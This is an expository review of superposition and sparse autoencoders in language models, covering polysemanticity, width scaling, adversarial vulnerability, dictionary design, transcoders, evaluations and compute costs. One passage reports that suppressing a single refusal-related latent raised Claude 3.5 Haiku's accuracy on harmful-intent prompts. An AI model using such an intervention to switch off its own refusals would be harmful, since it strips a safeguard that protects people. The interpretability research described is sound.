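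That audit counts clean poles, and if a pole is one sign of a neuron's output, as the term suggests, then a neuron that computes f₁ − f₂ has two of them. It would pass the audit even though two features share its only dimension. In the toy models, this way of sharing a dimension causes the least interference. A high share of clean poles would make neurons much easier to read, but it is compatible with a fair amount of superposition. It is also compatible with features that each spread weakly over many neurons, if the audit mostly covers strong activations.

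On the other hand, the capacity argument was supposed to explain neurons that mix unrelated things, so it has less to explain if most of the mixtures turn out to be related. Scherlis and colleagues say that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if its features are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data. "Diy" and "do it yourself" clearly fail this standard. The six phrases from Pythia would probably meet it, though nobody can check independence from a list of phrases alone.

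### How much each cause contributes

*Incidental polysemanticity* ends by asking whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and whether one could tell from the trained weights alone. In 2024, Lecomte and colleagues repeated the call for measurements. One later study measured a cause other than these two.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ask how often a neuron looks polysemantic only because two inputs contain the same word. A neuron that activates for both "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside may be responding only to the word. Standard measures count this as two concepts sharing a neuron.

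To separate the two, they took 407 nouns and verbs with several meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared the neurons that were active for pairs of words:

- the same word with the same meaning;
- the same word with different meanings;
- different words with the same meaning; and
- different words with different meanings.

In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. They express the difference as a share of the range between the most similar and least similar conditions:

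(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (both the same − both different).

This ratio was 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2 it fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, as one would expect if the model gradually resolves which meaning applies.

Ait Hou and Hwa say that the effect isn't merely inherited from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the model's input), but their control doesn't support this well. It required the ratio in the neurons to exceed the ratio in the embeddings, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across models. At most the earliest layers of GPT-2 could pass that test. This hardly matters for the question of capacity, because if two inputs reach the network as the same vector, a shared response to them needs no further explanation, whether or not the overlap comes from the embeddings.

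When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for word form in GPT-2, 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 lost that label, as did an average of 10.4% across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the adjustment covers only the 50 neurons that detect each word most reliably. In a separate count limited to inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form, but they warn against reading that as a general rate of inflation in polysemanticity scores.

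Shared words account for at least a modest part of what the standard scores measure as polysemanticity, and possibly a large part when the inputs are ambiguous words. The neurons that remain flagged could reflect superposition, but they could also reflect rotated directions, collisions at initialisation or related meanings. None of the measurements described here shows how many neurons each cause accounts for.

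Experiments could separate some of the causes. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network still computes the same thing, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps. If the features had collided by accident, the copies might diverge until each represents one feature. The paper suggests this as a way to repair a network, but it could also serve as a test. The result would need careful interpretation, because adding a neuron also relieves any shortage of neurons. Duplicating neurons in a layer that already has unused ones would be more informative, since the features there already had other neurons available.

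### How loss falls with width

One can also test the capacity argument by widening the network, without examining individual neurons. If features interfere because they share dimensions, the interference should decrease by a predictable amount.

Liu and colleagues made such a prediction in 2025, in work that Shi and colleagues describe. Suppose a layer stores all d features along directions spread roughly evenly over m dimensions. The average squared overlap between two directions is then about 1/m. If interference causes most of the loss, the loss should also fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it. Simulations with a toy model agreed with this prediction unless feature frequencies fell too steeply. On open-weight language models, Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width would reduce the loss by 47%. This is close to the predicted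 50%, although the quoted range narrowly excludes the predicted exponent of 1.

Applying the theory to language models meant treating tokens (words or pieces of words) as the features. Premise 1 then follows from counting for one part of the model, the head, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the vector has at most a few thousand dimensions in all but the largest models, so the token directions have to overlap.

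A dedicated code, the alternative to sharing, would store only the m most frequent tokens, so its loss would be roughly proportional to the total frequency of the tokens it dropped. Liu and colleagues found that a token's frequency is approximately proportional to one over its rank. With 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would then reduce a dedicated code's loss by only 18%. The fitted exponent is much closer to what a shared code would produce.

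This is probably the best quantitative evidence for sharing in large models, but it depends heavily on treating tokens as the features. A dedicated code would also give an exponent of 0.91 if feature frequencies fell as 1/rank^1.91. The measured token frequencies rule this out for tokens, but the features in the middle of the network may not be tokens, and their frequencies are unknown.

In Guo and colleagues' autoencoders, the loss falls as about 1/m only once the layer is wide enough to store every feature. An exponent close to 1 in language models would therefore suggest that they are wide enough to store every feature that matters. This doesn't quite fit the idea that larger models keep storing new features. The autoencoders may be the wrong guide to language models, since they are trained only to reproduce their input.

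Wider language models usually also have more layers and parameters, so a fit across existing models can't isolate the effect of width. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest changing the width or the feature statistics and testing whether interference predicts the resulting change in loss. A correct prediction would be much harder to explain another way than a matching exponent.

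### Adversarial attacks and the price of interference

Adversarial attacks offer another test of whether networks store features along overlapping directions. Interference between such features causes little error on ordinary inputs because few features are active and their contributions mostly cancel. If networks do store features this way, an attacker should be able to fool them easily by finding inputs on which the contributions don't cancel.

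The size of the effect follows from the definition of capacity. Take feature directions of length one, and suppose an attacker can change all the feature values slightly. The reading along the direction of feature i then changes by

Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) δⱼ,

where δⱼ is the change to feature j and the sum includes i itself. For a given total size of the change (the length of the vector δ), the attacker does best by making each δⱼ proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ, so that every term is positive. The reading changes by the size of δ multiplied by

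1/√Cᵢ.

A feature with its own dimension has a factor of 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has a factor of 1.4. In the earlier example of a million features in 1,500 dimensions, equal sharing gives each feature a capacity of 0.0015 and a factor of about 26. The attacker can then raise the reading of an inactive feature from 0 to 0.5 with a change of total size 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a feature with its own dimension. This change alters a typical feature by only about 0.00002.

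The shared code works because almost every feature is off, but in that input almost every feature is slightly active. Training on natural data would give the network little protection against such an input, since it almost never appears in that data.

Real attackers change pixels or words instead of features, so they may not be able to exploit the weakness that the calculation shows. For example, if earlier layers set weak signals to zero, most of the tiny changes would disappear before they could add up.

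Elhage and colleagues reported evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples in their toy models. Shi and colleagues also cite Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026) for the proposal that superposition explains adversarial vulnerability. If it does, a shared code has a drawback that its low loss on ordinary data doesn't reflect, and whether sharing is efficient depends on whether the measure of efficiency includes performance on adversarial inputs.

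Adversarial vulnerability alone wouldn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused features to share them. Two features that overlap by accident in a layer with spare dimensions are just as exposed as two that had to share. A network can also be easy to fool for reasons unrelated to overlap, such as large weights or a reliance on patterns that people don't notice.

A more demanding test is to make a network robust and see whether it uses less superposition. Adversarial training makes networks more robust by including attacked inputs in the training data. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity spreads over its latents, and found that adversarial training could increase this number while making the network more robust. Whether the number rose or fell depended on task difficulty and network size. This is hard to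 reconcile with a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. However, the estimate is subject to the sparse autoencoder's uncertainties, and a robust network might store more features while arranging the most exposed ones with less overlap.

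## How an expanded basis is built and what it gains

A list of a trained model's features and their directions would make many open questions about such models easier to settle. A sparse autoencoder is designed to estimate that list from the model's activations alone. Principal component analysis can't estimate it, because it returns at most m directions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) derives the method from the capacity argument. Superposition helps only when features are sparse, so each activation vector in a layer that uses superposition should be roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list. Finding that list is a sparse coding problem.

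### From activations to latents and back

Building a sparse autoencoder takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h at one place in the network for every token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these tools, used 500 million tokens per autoencoder.
2. Turn h into n latents, where n is much larger than m, using a table of weights U, a bias b and a ReLU: z = ReLU(Uh + b).
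3. Let only a few latents be active on any one token.
4. Rebuild the activation vector from the active latents: ĥ = Dz + c. Each column Dᵢ of D is the direction of one latent, and c is a constant vector.
5. Train U, b, D and c together to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

The directions Dᵢ are candidates for the model's feature directions, and the numbers zᵢ are candidates for the feature values. The researcher chooses the size n of the dictionary (the full set of latent directions) in advance, so n is not a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the release of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of sparse autoencoders, that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features.

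Researchers call U the encoder and D the decoder, although the encoder acts as a readout. It has the same form as the readout in Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder. Sparse optimisation might recover more, but a network's own layers can't run such a search, so the model may not be able to use a feature that only a search can find. This is a reason to keep the encoder simple, though nobody seems to have tested it.

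In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream halfway through a language model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. It is narrower than the MLP layers, so training on it takes less compute.

### Two ways to keep few latents active

The original method adds an L1 penalty to the loss:

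L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The number λ sets how strongly latent activity is penalized. Each direction Dᵢ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its direction. Templeton and colleagues instead allowed any length but multiplied each latent in the penalty by the length of its direction, so that this rescaling doesn't change the penalty.

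The penalty also makes the latents' values too low. Suppose a single feature is active with value 0.8, a latent points exactly along its direction, and λ is 0.2. If the latent's value is z, the loss is (0.8 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 0.7. The latent's value is λ/2 too low, and a feature with a value below 0.1 leaves the latent at zero.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest of the n totals in Uh + b and sets the rest to zero. Training then mainly reduces the reconstruction error, so the latent in the example can take its full value of 0.8. TopK also lets researchers set the number of active latents directly, whereas with a penalty they have to try different values of λ and see how many active latents each produces.

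However, TopK activates exactly k latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or the key word of a sentence. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token across a batch. Another, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold, so whether one latent is active doesn't depend on how strongly the others respond.

A latent that is never among the k most active receives little training signal and may become permanently inactive, or "dead". Shi and colleagues report that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' large dictionaries were dead. Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed, and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents.

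Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs by training more than 200 sparse autoencoders on two small language models. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK preserved the models' predictions best, followed by TopK, and the L1 design came last. But with more than 200 active latents, their widest L1 autoencoders were best at matching single latents to named concepts. The choice of design clearly affects reconstruction, but its effect on interpretability is less clear. Shi and colleagues describe a blinded test in which people found the latents of a newer design about as interpretable as those of the L1 design, even though the newer design reconstructed activations better.

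### One activation, from vector to label

Suppose Claude 3 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that Templeton and colleagues studied, processes a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. The middle of the model produces one activation vector at each token. The encoder of their largest sparse autoencoder turns this vector into 33,554,432 latents, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. In this example, the active latents include number 31164353. The sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value, approximates the original vector. Over many tokens, these approximations account for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

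Researchers label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. For latent 31164353, nearly all of these texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activating examples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description fits the text exactly). The strong activations fitted the label very well, while the weak ones were less specific and included other landmarks in San Francisco.

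They also tested the label in other languages and on pictures. In each of several languages, this latent had the highest average activity of any latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they clamped the latent to ten times its normal maximum while the model wrote a reply, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

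This last check is the most informative. The label came from texts on which the latent is active, while the intervention took place in a conversation where it normally isn't, so the result could easily have failed to match the label. It is harder to establish whether the latent is active on every mention of the bridge, because that requires an unbiased sample of such mentions. Templeton and colleagues also chose this latent because its meaning is straightforward, so it isn't typical of the 34 million latents.

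### Where the compression goes

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the model. The model's layers still work with m numbers and read features along overlapping directions, with any interference that causes. Even if the rebuilt vector ĥ replaces h, the model still receives m numbers. The expanded description exists only in the autoencoder's hidden layer, which is separate from the model and much larger than h.

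*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a collection of sparse autoencoders from the team that develops the Qwen language models. For Qwen3-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, the autoencoders use 65,536 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. The encoder and the decoder each need 4,096 × 65,536 weights, or 537 million together. Each of the model's 36 layers has a separate autoencoder, for a total of about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model has.

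In return, each activation has a short description. Describing 50 active latents takes 1,200 bits, with 16 bits for each latent's address and eight for its value. The full activation vector takes 32,768 bits at the same precision. But the short description leaves out the residual error, and it can't be interpreted without the 537 million weights that define what each address stands for. The expansion is thus much like a codebook, which is large but stored only once and allows messages to be short.

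### Transcoders and links between latents

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the model computes with it. A latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it through the layer's neurons, and only through those that are active. Which neurons are active depends on the rest of the input, so one has to recalculate the strength of the link between the two latents for each input.

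A transcoder avoids this by standing in for the MLP layer. It has the same two maps as a sparse autoencoder, but training compares its result with the layer's output y instead of its input h:

ŷ = D ReLU(Uh + b) + c.

Shi and colleagues set out the advantage, which they credit to Dunefsky and colleagues. When latent i is active with value zᵢ, its transcoder adds the vector zᵢDᵢ to the residual stream. A latent j in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, with the weights uⱼ from its row of the encoder. Since the stream is a plain sum, latent i's direct contribution to latent j's total is

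zᵢ × (Dᵢ · uⱼ).

Only the first factor, the latent's value, depends on the input. If Dᵢ · uⱼ is 0.3, for example, latent i contributes 0.6 on an input where its value is 2, and 1.5 where its value is 5. One can compute the 0.3 from the weights before running any text, so a table of these products shows in advance how strongly each latent connects to each uⱼ.

A contribution of 0.6 doesn't mean that latent j becomes active, since that also depends on its other inputs and its bias. The formula also leaves out how the model's attention layers select which information to move between tokens. The diagram's main limitation is that it describes the transcoder, so it is only as accurate about the model as the transcoder's approximation of the MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat sparse autoencoders at a given sparsity on three small models. The Gemma Scope team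 found transcoders strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The results may differ because each team tuned its own main method more carefully.

Training a separate dictionary for each layer also creates duplicate latents. A feature that stays in the residual stream from layer 3 to layer 10 may get a latent in each of those layers, and the wiring diagram then shows a long chain of latents that only repeat the same feature. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Shi and colleagues mention a case where a cross-layer transcoder replaced a seven-step chain with latents at the first layer.

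Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders and draw an attribution graph, which traces how the latents active on one prompt lead to the model's answer. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add the transcoders' errors back in, so that the substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. In a set of case studies, researchers using this method reported that, by their own judgement, it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

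### From 4,000 latents to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer (transformers are the standard design for language models). According to Anthropic's summary of the same name, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A one-layer model has fairly shallow knowledge of language, and it was unclear whether the method would work on models people actually used.

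Templeton and colleagues answered it eight months later with three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They found that a dictionary generally has to be larger to include a latent for a rarer concept, which was a reason to go larger. But the share of dead latents, those that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, also grew with size, from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 had only 16 million latents, but 7% were dead, so about 15 million were in use.

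More recent releases include many dictionaries across layers and models instead of one large dictionary. Gemma Scope has more than 400 sparse autoencoders for three models. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Its 544 autoencoders, including versions with different widths and sparsity levels, have about 37 million latents in total, only slightly more than the largest single dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

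Developers also use these dictionaries to find faults in their own models. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model unexpectedly mixed some Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they responded during that answer and found a highly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and left the English answer intact. The team also added a training penalty on language-specific latents to discourage the model from switching languages. To reduce endless repetition, they boosted the latents associated with it to generate examples of the fault, which are otherwise rare, and trained the model against them.

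Shi and colleagues describe a similar experiment from Anthropic's November 2025 update on circuits research. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when the prompts also expressed harmful intent. Suppressing a single latent related to refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The update didn't test broadly for side effects, so the result shows that the latent strongly affects answers to those questions, but not that suppressing it leaves other behavior unchanged.

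### Are latents easier to read?

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents from their smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons from the same model. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and then used it to predict activity on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the latents. For 82% of the latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most were not copies of single neurons.

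Karvonen and colleagues used a similar test on a larger scale. A judge model reads a description of a latent and 14 passages, ten picked at random and four chosen because they activate the latent, and predicts which are which. In a second test, a classifier detects a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from one latent alone. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, sparse autoencoders scored above neurons, principal components and single coordinates of the residual stream on both tests. Those single coordinates are a weak baseline, however, because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

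The expanded basis's advantage over neurons may also depend on who interprets the neurons. Cammarata's 2026 audits found one main meaning in most of the neurons examined, but they used different models and newer tools than Templeton and colleagues did.

The tests are less useful for choosing between sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Shi and colleagues audit the benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues and report that only 7 of 34 versions of its metrics could distinguish differences between similar designs from random variation. The description score was among the noisier metrics.

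Compared with principal components, latents also describe an activation more compactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allowed each method 64 numbers per token, not counting the first principal component, and measured the share of the remaining variance that it failed to explain. One version of the comparison used the same 64 components for every token. The other picked the best 64 for each token separately, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Four of the nine models gave these results:

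| Model | Same 64 components | Best 64 components per token | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Choosing the principal components separately for each token reduces what they leave unexplained, but across the nine models they still leave 1.5 to 2.6 times as much unexplained as the sparse autoencoder does. The activations are therefore much sparser in the autoencoder's latents than in principal components. This fits the capacity argument, but a sparse autoencoder would probably do better even if the sparse directions were only a rotation of the original basis, because principal components follow the directions of greatest variance, which need not be the sparse ones.

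### Smaller circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Marks and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues review, looked for the circuits that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much intervening on each latent would change the model's performance, and kept the latents with the largest effects. About 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on the task, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

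This is a large gain in principle for someone who has to read every unit in the circuit, but the circuits that Marks and colleagues actually interpreted were smaller and accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour. Their circuits also included the autoencoders' errors as extra parts, and removing these errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The contrast with neurons is also disputed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of latents.

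Two latents may respond to nearly the same texts but affect the model differently, and circuits can help tell them apart when descriptions of single latents do not. In a May 2026 test that Shi and colleagues describe, a language model had to pick, from three to five latents with similar descriptions, the one that would steer a given prompt. They score the rankings so that 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that activated each latent most, the score was 0.457, close to guessing. Adding the later latents that each one connects to improved it to 0.381, and adding all the available information brought it to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups of latents, but it suggests that even a good description of when a latent is active is surprisingly little help in predicting what it does.

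### Where simpler tools win

If the concept is known in advance, a researcher can skip the dictionary. They can train a linear probe on labelled examples, or use the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. To change the model's behaviour, they can also finetune it (train it a little further) or ask for the behaviour in the prompt.

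Wu and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with sparse autoencoders on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, and Shi and colleagues give the results. On detection, the latents lost to five supervised methods, all of which had only small sets of artificial examples to learn from. On steering, a judge model rated whether the concept appeared in the model's reply, whether the reply followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The combined score ran from 0 to 2:

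| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with a rank-one change | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.165 |

Part of the gap came from picking the wrong latents. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic labels to find a latent for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose the latents, steering with them came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common finetuning method, but prompting still performed better. The improvement also required labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

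Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes on latents in four situations that should favour them: few examples, a rare class, some wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Every latent is a function of the activation vector, so it can't add information, but it could make the existing information easier to use in these situations. In all four, probes on latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, although they did better on some datasets. Adding latent probes to a mixture of other probes brought no consistent improvement.

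This doesn't contradict the favourable results of Karvonen and colleagues. In their test each method had to detect the concept from a single number, and one latent is a better choice than one neuron or one coordinate. Logistic regression can combine all m coordinates and use the labels to find the best direction for the concept. Training fixed the latent's direction before anyone chose the concept, and any part of the concept left in the residual error was lost.

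### Finding concepts that nobody named

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test the wrong task. A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, whereas a dictionary provides candidate concepts before anyone has chosen a target. Shi and colleagues agree that the benchmarks on named concepts don't measure how useful dictionaries are for discovering new ones. If the defenders are right, a researcher could use both tools, first finding a concept in a dictionary and then training a probe to detect it reliably.

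Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on a misspelled variable name in a short Python program. It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It responded to division by zero and invalid inputs as well, so it seemed to represent errors in code generally. When they clamped it to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have had without the mistake.

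Anyone is unlikely to have prepared a labelled dataset for exactly this concept, but the example was chosen because it worked. Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, sycophancy and security flaws. They caution against reading much into the existence of these latents, because a model needs to represent lying to understand a story about a liar. The language-mixing fault in the Qwen model is a weaker example of discovery, because Chinese is an obvious concept to look for once Chinese words have appeared in the answer, and a difference in means might have worked just as well.

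Board games allow a more systematic test, because researchers know every property of the board and can train the autoencoder without that information. Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 with language models trained on the written moves of chess games. For each property, such as which piece stands on a given square, they looked for latents that indicated it with at least 95% precision, then used those latents to reconstruct the boards of new games. The best dictionary scored 0.85 out of 1, according to Shi and colleagues. Probes trained on the correct answers scored 0.98, and dictionaries for a chess model with random weights scored 0.01. The dictionaries therefore recovered much of the trained model's information about the board without being given the correct answers. On a stricter measure of how well single latents match the properties, the best dictionary scored only 0.48, compared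 with 0.98 for the probes.

Marks and colleagues repaired a classifier using the same ability. They trained it to predict people's professions from the activations of Pythia-70M, on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They found the 67 latents that most affected its predictions, and a person reviewed these and switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to professions. On balanced data, accuracy for the classifier's worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random latents changed nothing. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, this accuracy rose only from 18% to 50%. Retraining the classifier after the edit raised it to around 90% for both models, close to what a classifier trained on balanced data achieves.

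The repair didn't need examples that separated gender from profession, whereas training a probe for gender would have. But the person who read the latents knew the task and could guess what the misleading cue would be. Marks and colleagues also didn't compare the result with removing a supervised direction for gender, so the experiment doesn't show that a dictionary is the best way to remove a cue someone already suspects.

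Outside language, a dictionary's latents can sometimes be checked against scientific data. Shi and colleagues describe work by Kendiukhov (2026), who built dictionaries for two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the latents matched entries in biological databases. Kendiukhov also compared the latents with experiments in which biologists had suppressed individual transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Only 3 of the 48 factors produced a specific response in the latents that should have tracked them.

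## What the expanded basis costs in compute and lost information

A sparse autoencoder with many latents is far larger than the part of the model it describes. For a residual stream of width 4,096, an autoencoder with 2²⁰ latents (about a million) has 8.6 billion weights in its encoder and decoder combined. A standard transformer block of that width, with one attention layer and one MLP layer, has about 12 × 4,096² weights, or 0.2 billion. The autoencoder is therefore about 43 times the size of a block, though it covers only one place in the network. By comparison, a linear probe for one chosen concept needs 4,096 weights.

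Running the dictionary takes less compute than its size suggests, because the decoder only has to add up the directions of the active latents, perhaps 50 of them. But the encoder has to compute a total for each of the million latents to find out which are active. That takes 4.3 billion multiplications per token, roughly half as many as running an entire 8-billion-parameter model.

### Training and storage

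Templeton and colleagues note that the compute for training a dictionary grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary to convergence on GPT-4's activations grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute then grows as n^1.65, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents takes about 45 times as much compute. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents.

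The best published compute total is for the 2024 suite of sparse autoencoders covering Google's Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports using more than 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind (2024) put the same total at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for generating that model's distillation labels (training targets from another model).

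The suite took a lot of compute to train because it contains more than 2,000 autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues trained them at three sites in every layer of two models, with several sparsity levels at each site. No single autoencoder needed an especially large amount of compute. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one with 131,000 latents could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or 8 billion tokens in about a day.

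Storage was also a substantial cost. The activations from one site in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once with the language model.

For later suites, sizes are easier to find than compute figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced tools for the five Gemma 3 models, gives about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters, but no compute figure. The five models have about 44 billion parameters in total. The published widths in *Qwen-Scope* imply about 250 billion encoder and decoder weights, compared with about 113 billion parameters in the seven models it covers.

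Cross-layer transcoders are even harder to scale, because each latent can write to its own layer and every later one. A model with 20 layers therefore needs 210 decoder tables instead of 20. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the Gemma 3 suite, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the arithmetic in a naive implementation. By skipping inactive latents, they reduced the arithmetic's growth to roughly linear in the number of layers, but the parameters still had to be split across many chips. They released these transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

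Anyone can download these suites, so other researchers don't have to pay for the training again. A new model needs a new suite, though.

### Evaluation and labelling

Testing a dictionary usually takes less compute than training it. Shi and colleagues report that the eight-metric benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues takes about 110 minutes per dictionary on one consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup. Testing two thousand dictionaries would take about five months on that card. But comparing similar designs requires repeated runs because the scores are noisy. The audit of that benchmark used 500 to 650 H100 hours for evaluation and only about 84 for training dictionaries.

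Labeling the latents is additional work that grows with their number. A person who spent one minute on each of the 12 million working latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 100 working years. Language models can do this faster, but a judge model that read 14 passages per latent, as in the benchmark, would have to read about 520 million passages to check the labels in *Qwen-Scope* once.

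Checks that use little compute can also miss bad labels. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers these cases, so it can score well on a test that mostly checks examples where the latent is active, even though it wrongly predicts activity on many other uses of "stop". Detecting such false predictions with GPT-4 takes a very large amount of compute, so Gao and colleagues used a less demanding method that describes latents as short word patterns with wildcards. Such patterns can't express most abstract concepts. Gao and colleagues also warn that overly broad labels become a worse problem as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

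### How much variance is missing

A dictionary's residual error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers have called this error "dark matter", but they use the term for several quantities. One is the share of activation variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained, which was at most 35% for each of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

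Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how this share changes with the number of latents. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, Shi and colleagues give their fitted curve as

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

| Latents | Unexplained variance according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
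| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| 33,554,432 | 20% |

The last row lies beyond the measured widths. According to the curve, halving the distance to the 18.6% floor takes about nine times as many latents, and no number of latents gets below that floor.

Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results for GPT-4, and their formula gives a floor of 18.9% with 60 active latents. The close agreement may be a coincidence, since the models and layers differ. In the same formula, the floor falls from 19.9% with 32 active latents to 17.7% with 128, so it depends on the required sparsity and isn't a fixed property of the model.

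To find out what the residual contains, Engels and colleagues used a linear map to try to predict it from the original activation vector. Depending on the dictionary, the prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, averaged over coordinates. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries widened at a fixed sparsity, while the rest stayed roughly constant.

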